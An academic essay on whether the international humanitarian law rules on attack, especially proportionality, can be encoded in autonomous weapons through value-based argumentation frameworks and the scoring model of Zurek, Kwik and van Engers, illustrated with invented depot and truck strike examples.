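# Encoding International Humanitarian Law as Values and Arguments in Autonomous Agents

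## The rules on attack that a machine would have to apply

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It binds every party to a war, regardless of who started it or why, and much of it limits whom and what an attacker may strike and how much harm to civilians an attack may cause. Most of the written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The Protocol is addressed to people, and Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

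Some of that planning and deciding now involves software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has observed that systems using artificial intelligence already inform decisions on whom or what to attack. An autonomous weapon system does more than inform decisions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) defines it as a weapon that, once activated, selects its own targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. States agreed in 2019 that IHL applies fully to such weapons, so the legal tests still apply to whatever part of a commander's job a system takes over.

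Some researchers in AI and law think a system can compute rules that states wrote for human commanders. Most of them build on values, meaning abstract goods, such as civilian protection, that an action satisfies to a greater or lesser degree. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, have a practical reason for this. A human commander puts no number on military advantage or civilian harm, but a program has to, and degrees of satisfaction give it two quantities to compare. That suits a rule that weighs one thing against another. Whether values also suit the rest of the law on attack depends on how much of that law consists of weighing, and on a close reading of the treaty, rather little of it does.

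Boulanin and his co-authors report that states and experts disagree about whether IHL requires human judgement. Some read it as regulating only effects, so that armed forces may use any mix of humans and machines as long as the consequences are lawful. Others think it also requires human beings to evaluate and judge. On the second reading, a system that computed every test correctly would still not satisfy the law on its own.

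### Five forms of rule

The simplest rules forbid an act whatever it would achieve. Under Article 35 of the Protocol, in the United Nations text, no party may use weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Article 40 forbids ordering that there be no survivors. Article 51 forbids reprisals against civilians and weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Other treaties ban particular types of weapon. A *flat prohibition* of this sort gives a yes or no answer that depends on a description of the proposed act and not on the value of the target. In a computer system it would naturally work as a filter, a test that removes an option whatever its merits.

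Injury can be judged "unnecessary" only by comparing it with some military purpose. But Article 36 obliges states to examine the legality of each new weapon when they develop or acquire it, so this comparison should be made before the weapon reaches a commander. Article 56 contains both a ban and an exception, and a machine needs both in its code. The article forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even where they are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and so cause severe civilian losses. A dam loses this protection if the enemy uses it outside its normal function, in regular, significant and direct support of military operations, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

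*Classification* rules sort people and things into kinds. Distinction is one such rule, under which attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians who directly participate in hostilities, and military objectives (Articles 48, 51 and 52). The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work from Médecins Sans Frontières, stresses that an object must meet two conditions together to count as a military objective. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge can therefore be a military objective while an armoured column needs it and become a civilian object once the front has moved on.

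People can also gain or lose protection. A civilian loses it while taking a direct part in hostilities and regains it afterwards. A combatant gains it under Article 41 on becoming *hors de combat* (out of the fight). He is *hors de combat* if he is in enemy hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is incapacitated by wounds or sickness, provided in each case that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The article protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as *hors de combat*, so failing to notice a surrender does not excuse an attack if an attentive attacker would have seen it. In cases of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian (Article 50) and to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not serving the enemy's military effort (Article 52).

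Under these rules, no reason for attacking a civilian, however strong, makes that civilian a lawful target. The definition of a military objective includes military advantage, but only as a condition that an object meets or fails, and even a huge advantage cannot make up for a missing contribution to military action. Grzebyk notes in *Human and Non-Human Targets in International Armed Conflicts* that several key terms of targeting law have no treaty definition, which leaves the parties a lot of room for interpretation. A programmer would have to choose one interpretation of each term.

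Proportionality is the rule that requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage. It applies once the target is lawful, and it forbids the attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects that the attacker should expect as incidental harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, finds the same wording in three provisions. Article 51(5)(b) classes a disproportionate attack as a kind of indiscriminate attack, Article 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibits planners from launching one, and Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to call off an attack if it becomes clear late that it would be disproportionate.

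The proportionality rule sets a *threshold on a balance*. It applies to each attack separately, and an attack either crosses the threshold or doesn't. The treaty does not say where the threshold is. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law finds no objective standard for "excessive" in IHL, Gillard calls the standard wide but not indeterminate, and lawyers disagree about whether civilian harm and military advantage can be measured on one scale at all. The Guide counts only the advantage the particular attack would bring, because the goal of winning the war would outweigh any amount of civilian harm.

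Article 57 adds two rules that require an attacker to compare options. Planners must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and where several objectives would yield a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Proportionality also depends on civilian harm and military advantage, but a strike can satisfy one test and fail the other. Suppose an ammunition depot stands beside a market. A strike at noon would probably kill ten civilians and a strike at midnight one, with the same effect on the depot. If ten deaths are not excessive for so important a depot, the noon strike is proportionate but still unlawful, because a feasible alternative does less harm. If the target is instead a single truck and the least harmful strike available would kill ten civilians, that strike may well be disproportionate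 even though no better option exists.

The rest of Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. These duties to act are awkward for a system that scores candidate attacks, because it will never issue a warning unless somebody has included "warn first" among its options, and it will not recheck a target unless something triggers the check. Fulfilling one duty also does not discharge another. According to the Guide, warning civilians to leave the area does not satisfy the proportionality rule.

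### Which rules bind every state

Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and some, including the United States, have not. Customary law fills most of the gap. Its rules grow out of general state practice and bind states whether or not they have ratified a treaty on the same matter. The ICRC's *List of customary rules of international humanitarian law* (2005) covers the whole subject of attack, from distinction (Rules 1 to 10) to particular weapons (Rules 72 to 86). The main rules are listed below, sorted by form.

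| Form | Rules on attack | Standing as custom |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prohibition | Weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are by nature indiscriminate; denial of quarter | Custom in all armed conflicts |
| Classification | Distinction; protection of those *hors de combat* | Custom in all armed conflicts, with doubtful cases less settled |
| Comparison of options | Choice of means and methods; choice among similar targets | Custom; the rule on choosing among targets only arguably so in civil wars |
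| Threshold on a balance | Proportionality | Custom in all armed conflicts |
| Duty to act | Verify, warn, cancel or suspend | Custom in all armed conflicts |

Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) conclude in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* that state practice establishes the proportionality rule for both international and non-international conflicts. Gillard reports general agreement on that point but less agreement on the details. Some writers think the customary rule is broader and protects people other than civilians, and some states that are not party to the Protocol deny that a disproportionate attack is a kind of indiscriminate attack.

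Customary law is unclear or not uniform on some points that matter to a designer. In civil wars, it is unclear whether members of an armed opposition group can be targeted because they are members or are civilians who lose protection only while they fight, so the classification test lacks an agreed category for the people it will be applied to most often. Custom prohibits everyone from using poison, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, but the ban on anti-personnel landmines binds only the states that accepted it by treaty, so a weapon filter has to account for who is using the weapon.

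### The reasonable commander

The proportionality rule concerns harm that "may be expected" and advantage that is "anticipated". The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law concludes from this that legality depends on an honest evaluation of what commanders knew when they planned the attack, not on hindsight. A rule based on outcomes could not guide anyone deciding whether to attack. A commander who bombs a barracks and kills a family whose presence nobody could have discovered has not broken the rule, but one who expects fifty civilian deaths for a trivial gain has broken it even if those deaths do not occur.

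The commander's decision is judged by how a competent person would have reasoned in the same situation, not by the commander's own opinion. The usual formulation comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried a Bosnian Serb general who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the position of the actual perpetrator, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the "reasonable commander" standard. The rule is the same in every setting, but what counts as reasonable varies. Gillard contrasts deliberate targeting, where staff can study the expected harm carefully, with dynamic targeting in the heat of battle.

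The standard is convenient for a machine in one respect, because it requires a forecast to be defensible, not always correct. A count of casualties afterwards therefore cannot by itself show whether a system complied. The requirement of "reasonable use of the information" also counts against a system that ignores the part of its sensor data that shows children in the courtyard.

Criminal judgements are a poor guide to where the tests should be set, because an attack can breach the Protocol without meeting the standard for a conviction. According to the ICTY's summary of the Galić judgement, if a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim to be a combatant. Under Article 50 of the Protocol, however, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the person as a civilian. The statute of the International Criminal Court likewise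 requires harm that is "clearly" excessive, and Gillard warns against reading the statute's limits back into the Protocol. If an engineer tuned a system to avoid only what courts have punished, it would be too permissive.

The standard also leaves questions open. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor listed those that remain even after one accepts the principle of proportionality, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reproduces the list: what relative values to give military advantage and civilian injury, what to include in the totals, over what time and area to measure, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops to spare civilians. A program needs at least a method for answering these questions before it faces its first case, whereas a human commander can answer them tacitly as each case arises.

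### Where the tests fall in the targeting cycle

The ICRC asks, in logical order, whether the weapon or tactic is permitted, whether the target is lawful, and whether the incidental harm is acceptable. Armed forces address these questions in a different order because they do so while planning. Kwik and colleagues describe a six-step cycle, drawn from US and NATO practice, and assign each legal test to a step.

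The first step is *goal analysis*, in which the commander works out what the order is meant to achieve and how best to achieve it. No legal test applies yet, but the goal determines what later counts as military advantage. If the aim is to halt supplies for a week, putting a bridge out of use for ten years may add little military advantage.

In *target analysis*, the staff identify what they could strike, such as a road bridge and a rail yard. At this stage they apply the rule of distinction and the duty to verify targets, and make a first estimate of the risk to civilians. If the bridge and the yard would serve the purpose about equally well, they must also choose the one they expect to be less dangerous to civilians to attack.

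*Capability analysis* matches possible weapons and methods to the targets, and it is the most demanding stage legally. The staff compare weapons, timings and angles of attack to minimise incidental harm, then ask whether the remaining harm would be excessive. Neither test applies if no civilian harm is expected. The earlier legal review should already have excluded unlawful weapons, but Kwik and colleagues add a check at this stage so that a system can refuse its own use if the review missed one.

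In *capability assignment*, the commander decides which weapon to use against which target and passes the order down. From then until the attack can no longer be stopped, the earlier tests must be repeated with new information. Warnings go out where they are required. If a refugee column starts to cross the bridge, the duty to cancel or suspend the attack may apply.

*Execution* repeats the whole cycle at the tactical level and ends in an irreversible act, such as releasing a weapon that its user cannot recall. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the user of an autonomous weapon can commit to force much further in advance, based on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the attack and without necessarily knowing the exact target, place or moment. If the weapon then loses contact with its user, only the weapon could detect that those assumptions are wrong.

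The last step is *assessment*, in which the force checks what the attack did to the enemy and to civilians, then uses the results in the next round of goal analysis. At this step, the law requires states to prevent and address violations and to prosecute serious ones. For a machine, this means keeping records that let investigators reconstruct what the system detected, what it predicted, and which tests it ran.

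## What a value is in a formal model of argument

Two officers can agree that a strike would destroy an ammunition depot and would probably kill ten civilians, and still disagree about whether to go ahead. They differ over what matters more, and neither has made a mistake of fact or logic. Researchers in AI and law turned to values because of similar disputes in court. Judges often hear sound arguments for opposite outcomes, and in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon set out to explain how a judge can rationally prefer one. He took the main idea from Chaïm Perelman, who wrote on law and rhetoric and held that an argument's success depends on the values of its particular audience.

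In Bench-Capon's model, a value is just a label on an argument, and it helps determine whether an objection to that argument succeeds. He built the model on an older one that has no values.

### Arguments and attacks

Phan Minh Dung introduced *abstract argumentation frameworks* in 1995. Such a framework leaves out what the arguments are made of and keeps only which ones conflict. Formally, it is a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a relation on that set. attacks(A, B) means that A is an objection to B. One can draw the framework as a graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows.

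The guiding thought is that a reasonable person accepts an argument only if they can answer every objection to it. Dung turned this into a test on sets of arguments, using four definitions:

- A set is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another argument in it.
- An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set if, whenever some argument attacks it, a member of the set attacks that attacker.
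- A conflict-free set is *admissible* if every member is acceptable with respect to the set.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that nobody can enlarge without making it inadmissible.

A preferred extension is, in effect, a complete position that someone could hold consistently and defend against all comers.

The earlier example of the depot beside the market gives two arguments, *Strike* ("strike the depot") and *Spare* ("do not strike, because civilians are near"). Their conclusions contradict each other, so each attacks the other. The set containing only *Strike* is admissible because *Strike* defends itself by attacking its only attacker, and the same is true of the set containing only *Spare*. A set containing both is not conflict-free. There are therefore two preferred extensions, and nothing in the framework favours either.

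We can add a third argument, *Closed* ("the market is closed today"), which attacks *Spare*. Nothing attacks *Closed*, so *Spare* cannot be defended against it, and the only preferred extension left contains *Closed* and *Strike*.

The deadlock in the first version comes from the loop of two arrows. In a finite framework where no argument attacks itself, more than one preferred extension can exist only if the arrows form a loop with an even number of arguments. Without loops there is exactly one preferred extension, which can be found by accepting every argument that has no attacker, deleting the arguments they attack, and repeating with the rest until none remain.

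### Ranking the values

Bench-Capon extends Dung's pair with a set V of values, a function val that gives each argument one value from V, and a set P of audiences. An audience is a ranking of the values. The result is a *value-based argumentation framework*, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩.

In this framework an attack can fail. Argument A *defeats* argument B for an audience if A attacks B and that audience does not prefer B's value to A's. If both arguments have the same value, or the audience has not ranked their values, the attack succeeds as it would in Dung's framework. To find which arguments an audience should accept, one removes the failed attacks and applies Dung's definitions to what is left.

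Bench-Capon's main example is a standard puzzle about property. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, enters Carla's house and uses some of hers. Argument A is that Hal was justified because his life was at stake, and its value is life. Argument B is that it is wrong to infringe someone's property rights. It attacks A, and its value is property. Argument C is that Hal has not infringed Carla's rights if he compensates her. It attacks B, and its value is also property. People who rank life above property accept A because B's attack on it fails. People who rank property above life also accept A, because C defeats B. Every audience accepts C because nothing attacks it.

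Bench-Capon calls arguments like A and C *objectively acceptable* because they are accepted under every ranking of the values. An argument accepted under only some rankings is *subjectively acceptable*. This distinction is the most attractive feature of the approach, since it can show that people with opposed priorities should agree on a particular conclusion.

Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first. Otherwise, if someone objected that Hal endangered Carla's life and the reply was that she had plenty of insulin, an audience could dismiss the reply by ranking life above truth. *Closed* is a factual argument, so it defeats *Spare* however highly an audience ranks civilian protection. If the facts are in doubt, two arguments labelled "fact" attack each other and the deadlock returns. Anyone who wants to persuade a doubter then has to settle the facts first.

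Computation is not a serious obstacle. *Value-based Argumentation*, a later survey of the field by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, reports that if no loop consists entirely of arguments with the same value, a single audience always gets exactly one preferred extension, and a fast algorithm finds it. Working out whether *some* ranking, or *every* ranking, would accept a given argument is much harder (these problems are NP-complete and coNP-complete respectively), but a weapon that runs on one programmed ranking does not need to solve either problem.

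### How an argument gets its value

So far the labels have been taken as given. Atkinson and Bench-Capon derive them from an *argumentation scheme*, a template for a common type of argument that holds until somebody raises one of a standard list of questions against it. Their template for practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do) has five parts: in circumstances R, perform action A, to bring about new circumstances S, which realise a goal G, which promotes a value V.

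In the depot example, the circumstances are that the depot supplies shells to enemy guns at the front. The action is a strike, the new circumstances are that the depot no longer exists, and the goal is that the guns run short of shells. The value is military advantage. The goal is a particular state of affairs, and the value is the reason for wanting it. Douglas Walton's earlier schemes included the goal but not the value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon found this inadequate because a person who discovers another way to reach the goal has no basis for calling it better or worse.

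The list now has seventeen *critical questions*, and each can generate an attack. The ones that matter most for a strike are below, each with a possible objection about the depot.

| Critical question | Possible objection | What decides whether the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as believed? | The building stores grain | Facts |
| Will the action have the stated result? | The bunker is too deep for this bomb | Facts |
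| Could others act so as to change the result? | The enemy may move the shells tonight | Facts |
| Is the value legitimate? | The real aim is to punish the town | Whether the value counts at all |
| Is there another way to reach the same goal? | Block the road from the depot instead | Nothing: the two arguments share a value and defeat each other |
| Does a side effect demote another value? | Shoppers will die | The ranking of values |
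| Does the action rule out another that promotes a different value? | The same aircraft could protect an evacuation | The ranking of values |

Much of the legal work of targeting belongs to the upper rows, where values are not compared. The ranking of values matters only in the last two rows. Verifying a target, for example, means trying to answer the first question.

A side effect also leads to a negative version of the scheme: do not perform action A, to avoid circumstances S, which would demote value V. *Spare* has this form, with the strike as A, deaths in the market as S, and civilian protection as V.

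Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an example from British road policy to show how much can depend on the ranking of values. A government wants fewer road deaths. It can install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, educate drivers, which costs money, or do nothing. Assuming that cameras make drivers slow down and that slower driving saves lives, a government that ranks its budget first, then life, then freedom, then compliance with the speed limit should install the cameras. If it swaps life and freedom, it should do nothing, even though the facts are the same, because it has no affordable way of saving lives that leaves privacy alone.

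### One ranking for every strike

The scheme gives *Strike* the value of military advantage and *Spare* the value of civilian protection. Each attacks the other. If the audience ranks protection first, *Spare* defeats *Strike*, *Strike*'s attack fails, and the only preferred extension contains *Spare*. If it ranks advantage first, the only preferred extension contains *Strike*. If it ranks neither above the other, both attacks succeed and the deadlock remains.

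Either ranking gives a definite answer about this strike, but a programmed system has to apply the same ranking to other strikes. The table compares each ranking's results with those of the proportionality rule. The comparison uses the earlier assumption that ten deaths are not excessive for a depot this important but are excessive for a single truck, and a new assumption that a thousand deaths would be excessive for either.

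| Target and expected civilian deaths | Protection ranked first | Advantage ranked first | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, none | Permitted | Permitted | Yes |
| Depot, one | Forbidden | Permitted | Yes |
| Depot, ten | Forbidden | Permitted | Yes |
| Truck, ten | Forbidden | Permitted | No |
| Depot, a thousand | Forbidden | Permitted | No |

The two values can be ranked in only two ways, and neither matches the law. Ranking protection first forbids every strike that is expected to harm any civilian, while ranking advantage first permits every strike that brings any advantage, even one that destroys a neighbourhood to hit a truck. Both rankings fail because the framework does not record amounts. The function val takes an argument and returns a value, and none of the framework's five components records how much of that value is at stake, so one expected death produces the same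 framework as a thousand.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon instead draw the attack in one direction only, from the "do not" argument to the "do" argument. If that attack fails, the audience accepts both arguments, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon label the objection "ineffective". The decision to strike is the same, but this version usefully keeps a record that the strike will harm civilians.

A ranking that changed from strike to strike, with advantage first for the depot and protection first for the truck, would fill in the table correctly but would not help anyone apply the proportionality test. Putting protection first for the truck means deciding that ten deaths are excessive for a truck, so the ranking would only record the test's outcome.

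The method was designed for law, and it does well on *Pierson v. Post*, decided in New York in 1805. Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. One argument was that pursuit alone gives a hunter no right to an animal, which promotes clear law. The other was that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough, which promotes useful activity, since foxes were vermin. The two arguments attack each other just as *Strike* and *Spare* do. The court preferred clarity, so Pierson won. A ranking suits that dispute because the court was choosing a rule for hunters in general, and the rule did not need to vary with how useful a particular hunt was. The method does badly on proportionality because the answer there has to vary with how much advantage and how much harm each attack would bring.

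Ranking the values also doesn't settle the choice between the noon strike, which would probably kill ten people, and the midnight strike, which would probably kill one. Both arguments have the value of military advantage and each excludes the other, so they defeat each other under any ranking. A planner with two ways of hitting one target will get this kind of loop without making any mistake, although Bench-Capon regards a loop of arguments with a single value as a sure sign of flawed reasoning.

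### Raising the objection only when harm is excessive

To fix this, the system could replace *Spare*, which it raises whenever civilians are near, with a narrower objection, *Excess*: "do not strike, because the expected civilian harm is excessive". If protection ranks first, *Excess* defeats *Strike* whenever the system raises it. The system would raise it for the truck and for the depot with a thousand deaths but not in the other three cases, which gives the correct result in every row of the table.

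However, the framework contributes only a single inference to this result, from "excessive" to "forbidden", which a programmer could write in one line. Something has to compare ten deaths with a truck and find them excessive before *Excess* can exist, so the legal judgement is complete before the argumentation starts. Bench-Capon explicitly assumes throughout that the parties already agree on which arguments to consider and which of them attack which. That simplification is harmless in an ordinary dispute, but here the whole question is whether *Excess* should be among the arguments.

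The ranking also serves no purpose, because protection must always come first. The law forbids excessive harm however much a commander wants the target. *Excess* then resembles a norm more than a value. Norms can enter these frameworks as arguments, and Bench-Capon and Modgil (2016) argue in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* that agents must be able to violate norms in unexpected situations. But the ban on excessive harm has no exception for a valuable enough target.

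The repair is also bad for accountability. An investigator who examined the framework after the depot strike would find no objection to *Strike*, just as if the market had been empty. The ten deaths would appear only in whatever calculation was used to leave out *Excess*.

The repaired framework can still handle disputes about the facts behind the objection, which would be useful in a system that had to defend its estimates. *Closed* attacks *Excess* just as it attacked *Spare*, and so does "the casualty estimate counts soldiers as civilians". The system might even represent the judgement itself as an argument. Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, notes that Bench-Capon and Modgil have also modelled arguments about which value to prefer. A framework of that kind could contain the argument "ten deaths are too many for one truck, so protection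 comes first here". This would make the judgement explicit and let other arguments attack it, but somebody would still have to supply the premise that ten is too many.

### From signs to degrees

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's second way of representing values comes closer to recording what an action does. They model possible situations as states and actions as transitions between them. Each transition gets a sign for each value: + if it promotes the value, – if it demotes it, and = if it leaves it unchanged. A strike can therefore have + for military advantage and – for civilian protection. A transition depends on what everyone does, so the same strike on a market can have – for civilian protection if the market is full and = if the shoppers have already gone home.

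That removes some false alarms, because *Spare* arises only where civilian protection has a minus sign. But a sign gives the direction of an effect without its size, so one death and a thousand deaths both get a minus sign.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon ran into this limit when they applied the method to a puzzle in which a farmer must ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time, without leaving the chicken alone with either the dog or the seeds. The farmer values progress. Returning to an earlier state is a setback, and rowing an item back to the starting bank is a smaller one that may be necessary. Signs cannot show that one setback is smaller than another, so they add a second kind of progress, ranked lower, which the smaller setback demotes.

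The same trick works surprisingly well on the depot. Split civilian protection into avoiding hundreds of deaths and avoiding a handful, split military advantage into major and minor, and rank the four values like this:

> avoiding hundreds of deaths > major advantage > avoiding a handful of deaths > minor advantage

If the depot counts as a major advantage, the truck as a minor one, and ten deaths as a handful, the depot strike is lawful with one death or ten and unlawful with a thousand, while the truck strike is lawful with none and unlawful with ten. Every result in the table is then correct. This repair, unlike the one with *Excess*, puts the legal judgement in the ranking, where a lawyer can inspect it before anybody uses the system.

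Using bands is crude, though, because two strikes in the same bands get the same answer, and at the edge of a band one more expected death can change the answer from lawful to unlawful. A designer can make the model less crude by adding more bands. With enough of them, the values change from labels into two scales, with a rule for comparing positions on them.

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, use a concept of value that Zurek introduced in 2017. In this sense, a value is an abstract idea, not tied to any one situation, that allows someone to assess an action or state of affairs and that influences behaviour. An action or state of affairs s satisfies a value x to some degree, written vₓ(s), which they assume for the sake of discussion is a real number. The system compares these degrees and has no fixed ranking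 of values.

Their targeting model has two main values, military advantage and civilians, and the second falls as expected harm rises. To see the difference this makes, give the strikes some invented scores between 0 and 1:

| Strike | Military advantage | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Depot at noon, ten deaths | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Depot at midnight, one death | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Truck at noon, ten deaths | 0.1 | 0.5 |

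The midnight strike is better than the noon strike because it is equal on one value and higher on the other, so nobody has to weigh advantage against lives to compare them. The two noon strikes have the same score for civilians but very different scores for advantage, so a rule can permit one and forbid the other, which no ranking of the two values could do. However, the rule must specify how much advantage justifies how much harm.

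Zurek and colleagues point out that assigning the scores is easy in some cases but not in others. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. It is much less clear whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's, or how destroying a museum and its art compares with destroying a hotel with civilians inside. Zurek and colleagues also treat the two main values as totals of more specific ones, such as ground gained and disruption of enemy activity, which breaks one hard question into several smaller ones.

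### What the numbers add to an ordering

People who are uneasy about putting numbers on deaths sometimes prefer to say only that one outcome is better than another. Verheij has studied how much these two approaches differ, using a formalism that ranks whole cases instead of values.

A *case model* consists of a finite set of cases and a preference ordering over them. Each case is a consistent description of a situation, and no two can be true together. The ordering must be transitive and total, which means that any two cases can be compared, though they may tie. An argument from premises to a conclusion is *presumptively valid* if, among the cases that fit the premises, one of the most preferred also fits the conclusion. Verheij's example is a driver who can maximise speed or safety, but not both. If the driver prefers the case with speed, then "maximise speed" follows presumptively from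 "drive". If the two cases tie, "maximise speed" and "maximise safety" each follow presumptively, but their conjunction does not.

The targeting example has four cases, all with ten expected deaths: striking the depot, leaving the depot, striking the truck, and leaving the truck. If striking the depot and leaving the truck tie for first place, and the other two tie below them, then the argument for striking is valid given the depot, and the argument for holding back is valid given the truck. Ranking whole cases can express this contrast, which a ranking of two values could not, because each case combines a particular target with a particular harm.

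In *Correct Grounded Reasoning with Presumptive Arguments* (2016), Verheij uses a standard theorem about orderings to prove that the preferences in case models are exactly those that numbers can represent. For every such ordering, there is a function v that assigns each case a positive whole number, with v(a) ≥ v(b) exactly when case a is at least as preferred as case b. Conversely, any assignment of numbers to the cases gives a legitimate ordering. These numbers also provide an arithmetic test of validity. The value of a set of premises is the highest number among the cases that fit them, and an argument is presumptively valid exactly when adding its conclusion to its premises leaves that value unchanged.

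He also proves a version that resembles probability. Here the strength of an argument is the sum of the numbers for the cases that fit both premises and conclusion, divided by the sum for all cases that fit the premises. If α is the largest number of cases that tie with one another, an argument is valid exactly when its strength is above 1/(α + 1). This works only if each case's number is more than α + 1 times the total for all the less preferred cases. In the targeting example α is 2, so the threshold is 1/3. If the two lower cases have 1 each, the upper two must each have more than 3 × 2 = 6, so we can give them 7. Given the depot, the argument for striking has strength 7/8 and the argument against has strength 1/8, so only the first is valid.

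A designer with a complete "better than" ordering of cases can always replace it with numbers and get the same answers. A critic who accepts the ordering therefore has little reason to reject numbers that only reproduce it.

However, the theorem requires a total ordering, and a lawyer who thinks that some losses cannot be compared will deny that one exists. The ordering covers only the cases on the list, so a strike with eleven expected deaths needs a new entry, whereas a function from harm to a score would handle it automatically. The theorem also assigns each number to a whole case and does not divide it into a military part and a civilian part.

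Finally, only the order of the numbers matters in the basic version. The pairs 7 and 1, 700 and 1, and 2 and 1 all represent the same preferences, so the numbers can be compared, but their ratios are arbitrary. A test that sets a maximum ratio of civilian harm to military advantage needs scores with meaningful ratios, which an ordering of cases alone cannot provide.

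## The targeting model of Zurek, Kwik and van Engers

To use scores for military advantage and civilian protection, a weapon needs one component to produce them and another to apply the law to them. The most developed design for a system that would do both comes from a small group of lawyers and computer scientists. Jonathan Kwik worked on it in the University of Amsterdam's law faculty, Tom van Engers in the university's informatics institute, and Tomasz Zurek at the Asser Institute in The Hague.

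Kwik and colleagues presented a first version at an online workshop in May 2022. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), a six-page paper with an experiment, followed that December at JURIX, an annual conference on AI and law. Zurek and colleagues set out the whole system in their 2023 article. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) is about how to combine the evaluation of an attack with uncertainty about its results. Mohajeri Parizi, who encoded the rules and wrote the software for the experiment, gives a refined and extended account of it in a doctoral thesis, *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures* (2024).

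### What the design takes for granted

Kwik and colleagues call the complete system hypothetical and "deliberately built optimistically", because it takes over every function of a commander, from choosing targets to minimising harm. They make no claim about whether or how its parts could be built. They aim to show that the task is possible "purely from a programming perspective", in answer to lawyers who say that no AI could apply distinction or proportionality.

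A real weapon might need only some parts of the model. A smart missile might run only the proportionality test, or a commander might do all the other tests and have a drone minimise harm. Zurek and colleagues hold that the commander stays legally responsible in every case. Whoever delegates a test must know how reliable the system is, predict roughly how it will behave in the field, and limit the conditions of its use accordingly.

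The legal tests need four functions that the design assumes but does not supply. The first turns a description of the battlefield into a list of possible attacks. The second removes attacks on unlawful targets. Zurek and colleagues take this filter as "granted", though they accept that in practice it would need sophisticated recognition of objects and situations. They expect some versions of it soon, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, but think it much harder to recognise a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities. The third function predicts the possible results of each attack and how likely each is. The fourth, an evaluation function written Φ, scores each predicted result on each value. Zurek and colleagues suggest either writing Φ as a formula or training it on human judgements, and they regard it as the most controversial element of the approach.

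Given these assumptions, the design can show that the rules can be written in a computable form, but not that a machine can tell fighters from civilians. The legal tests start only after another component has made that distinction.

### From a battlefield to two numbers

The commander gives the system an order as a set of thresholds, one for each value that matters to the operation. A commander who wants to gain ground, for instance, sets a minimum score for ground gained, one of the specific values that make up military advantage. Because any attack that reaches the thresholds fulfils the order, the system can change its plan when new information arrives.

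The system then generates its options, which Zurek and colleagues call *decisions*. Each decision combines a target, a weapon, ammunition and a method of delivery, so bombing the depot and shelling it are two different decisions.

The distinction filter then removes any decision directed at an unlawful target. A strike on the depot stays on the list despite the shoppers next door, because later steps deal with incidental harm.

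For each decision *d* that remains in situation *s*, the system lists the possible results and gives each result *r* a probability p(*r* | *s*, *d*), the chance of *r* if the force carries out *d* in *s*. A designer can set a threshold *t* and drop every result less likely than *t*. Zurek and colleagues describe *t* as marking a "reasonable chance" and add that ignoring extremely unlikely results could save computing time.

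The function Φ now gives each result a score for military advantage and a score for civilians, where a higher civilian score means less harm. The *expected satisfaction* of a value is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the probability of its result:

> ev(*d*) = Σ p(*r* | *s*, *d*) × v(*r*)

Suppose an aircraft can bomb the depot beside the market, and the prediction function returns three possible results. The scores are invented and run from –1 to 1.

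| Result | Probability | Military advantage | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb destroys the depot and hits a few shoppers | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The bomb destroys the depot and fire spreads through the market | 0.05 | 0.8 | –1 |
| The bomb misses and lands on open ground | 0.20 | 0 | 0.9 |

The expected military advantage is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.64. The expected score for civilians is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.05 × (–1) + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.58. Every later test uses only these two numbers, apart from the checks on weapons and on any extra goals the commander has set.

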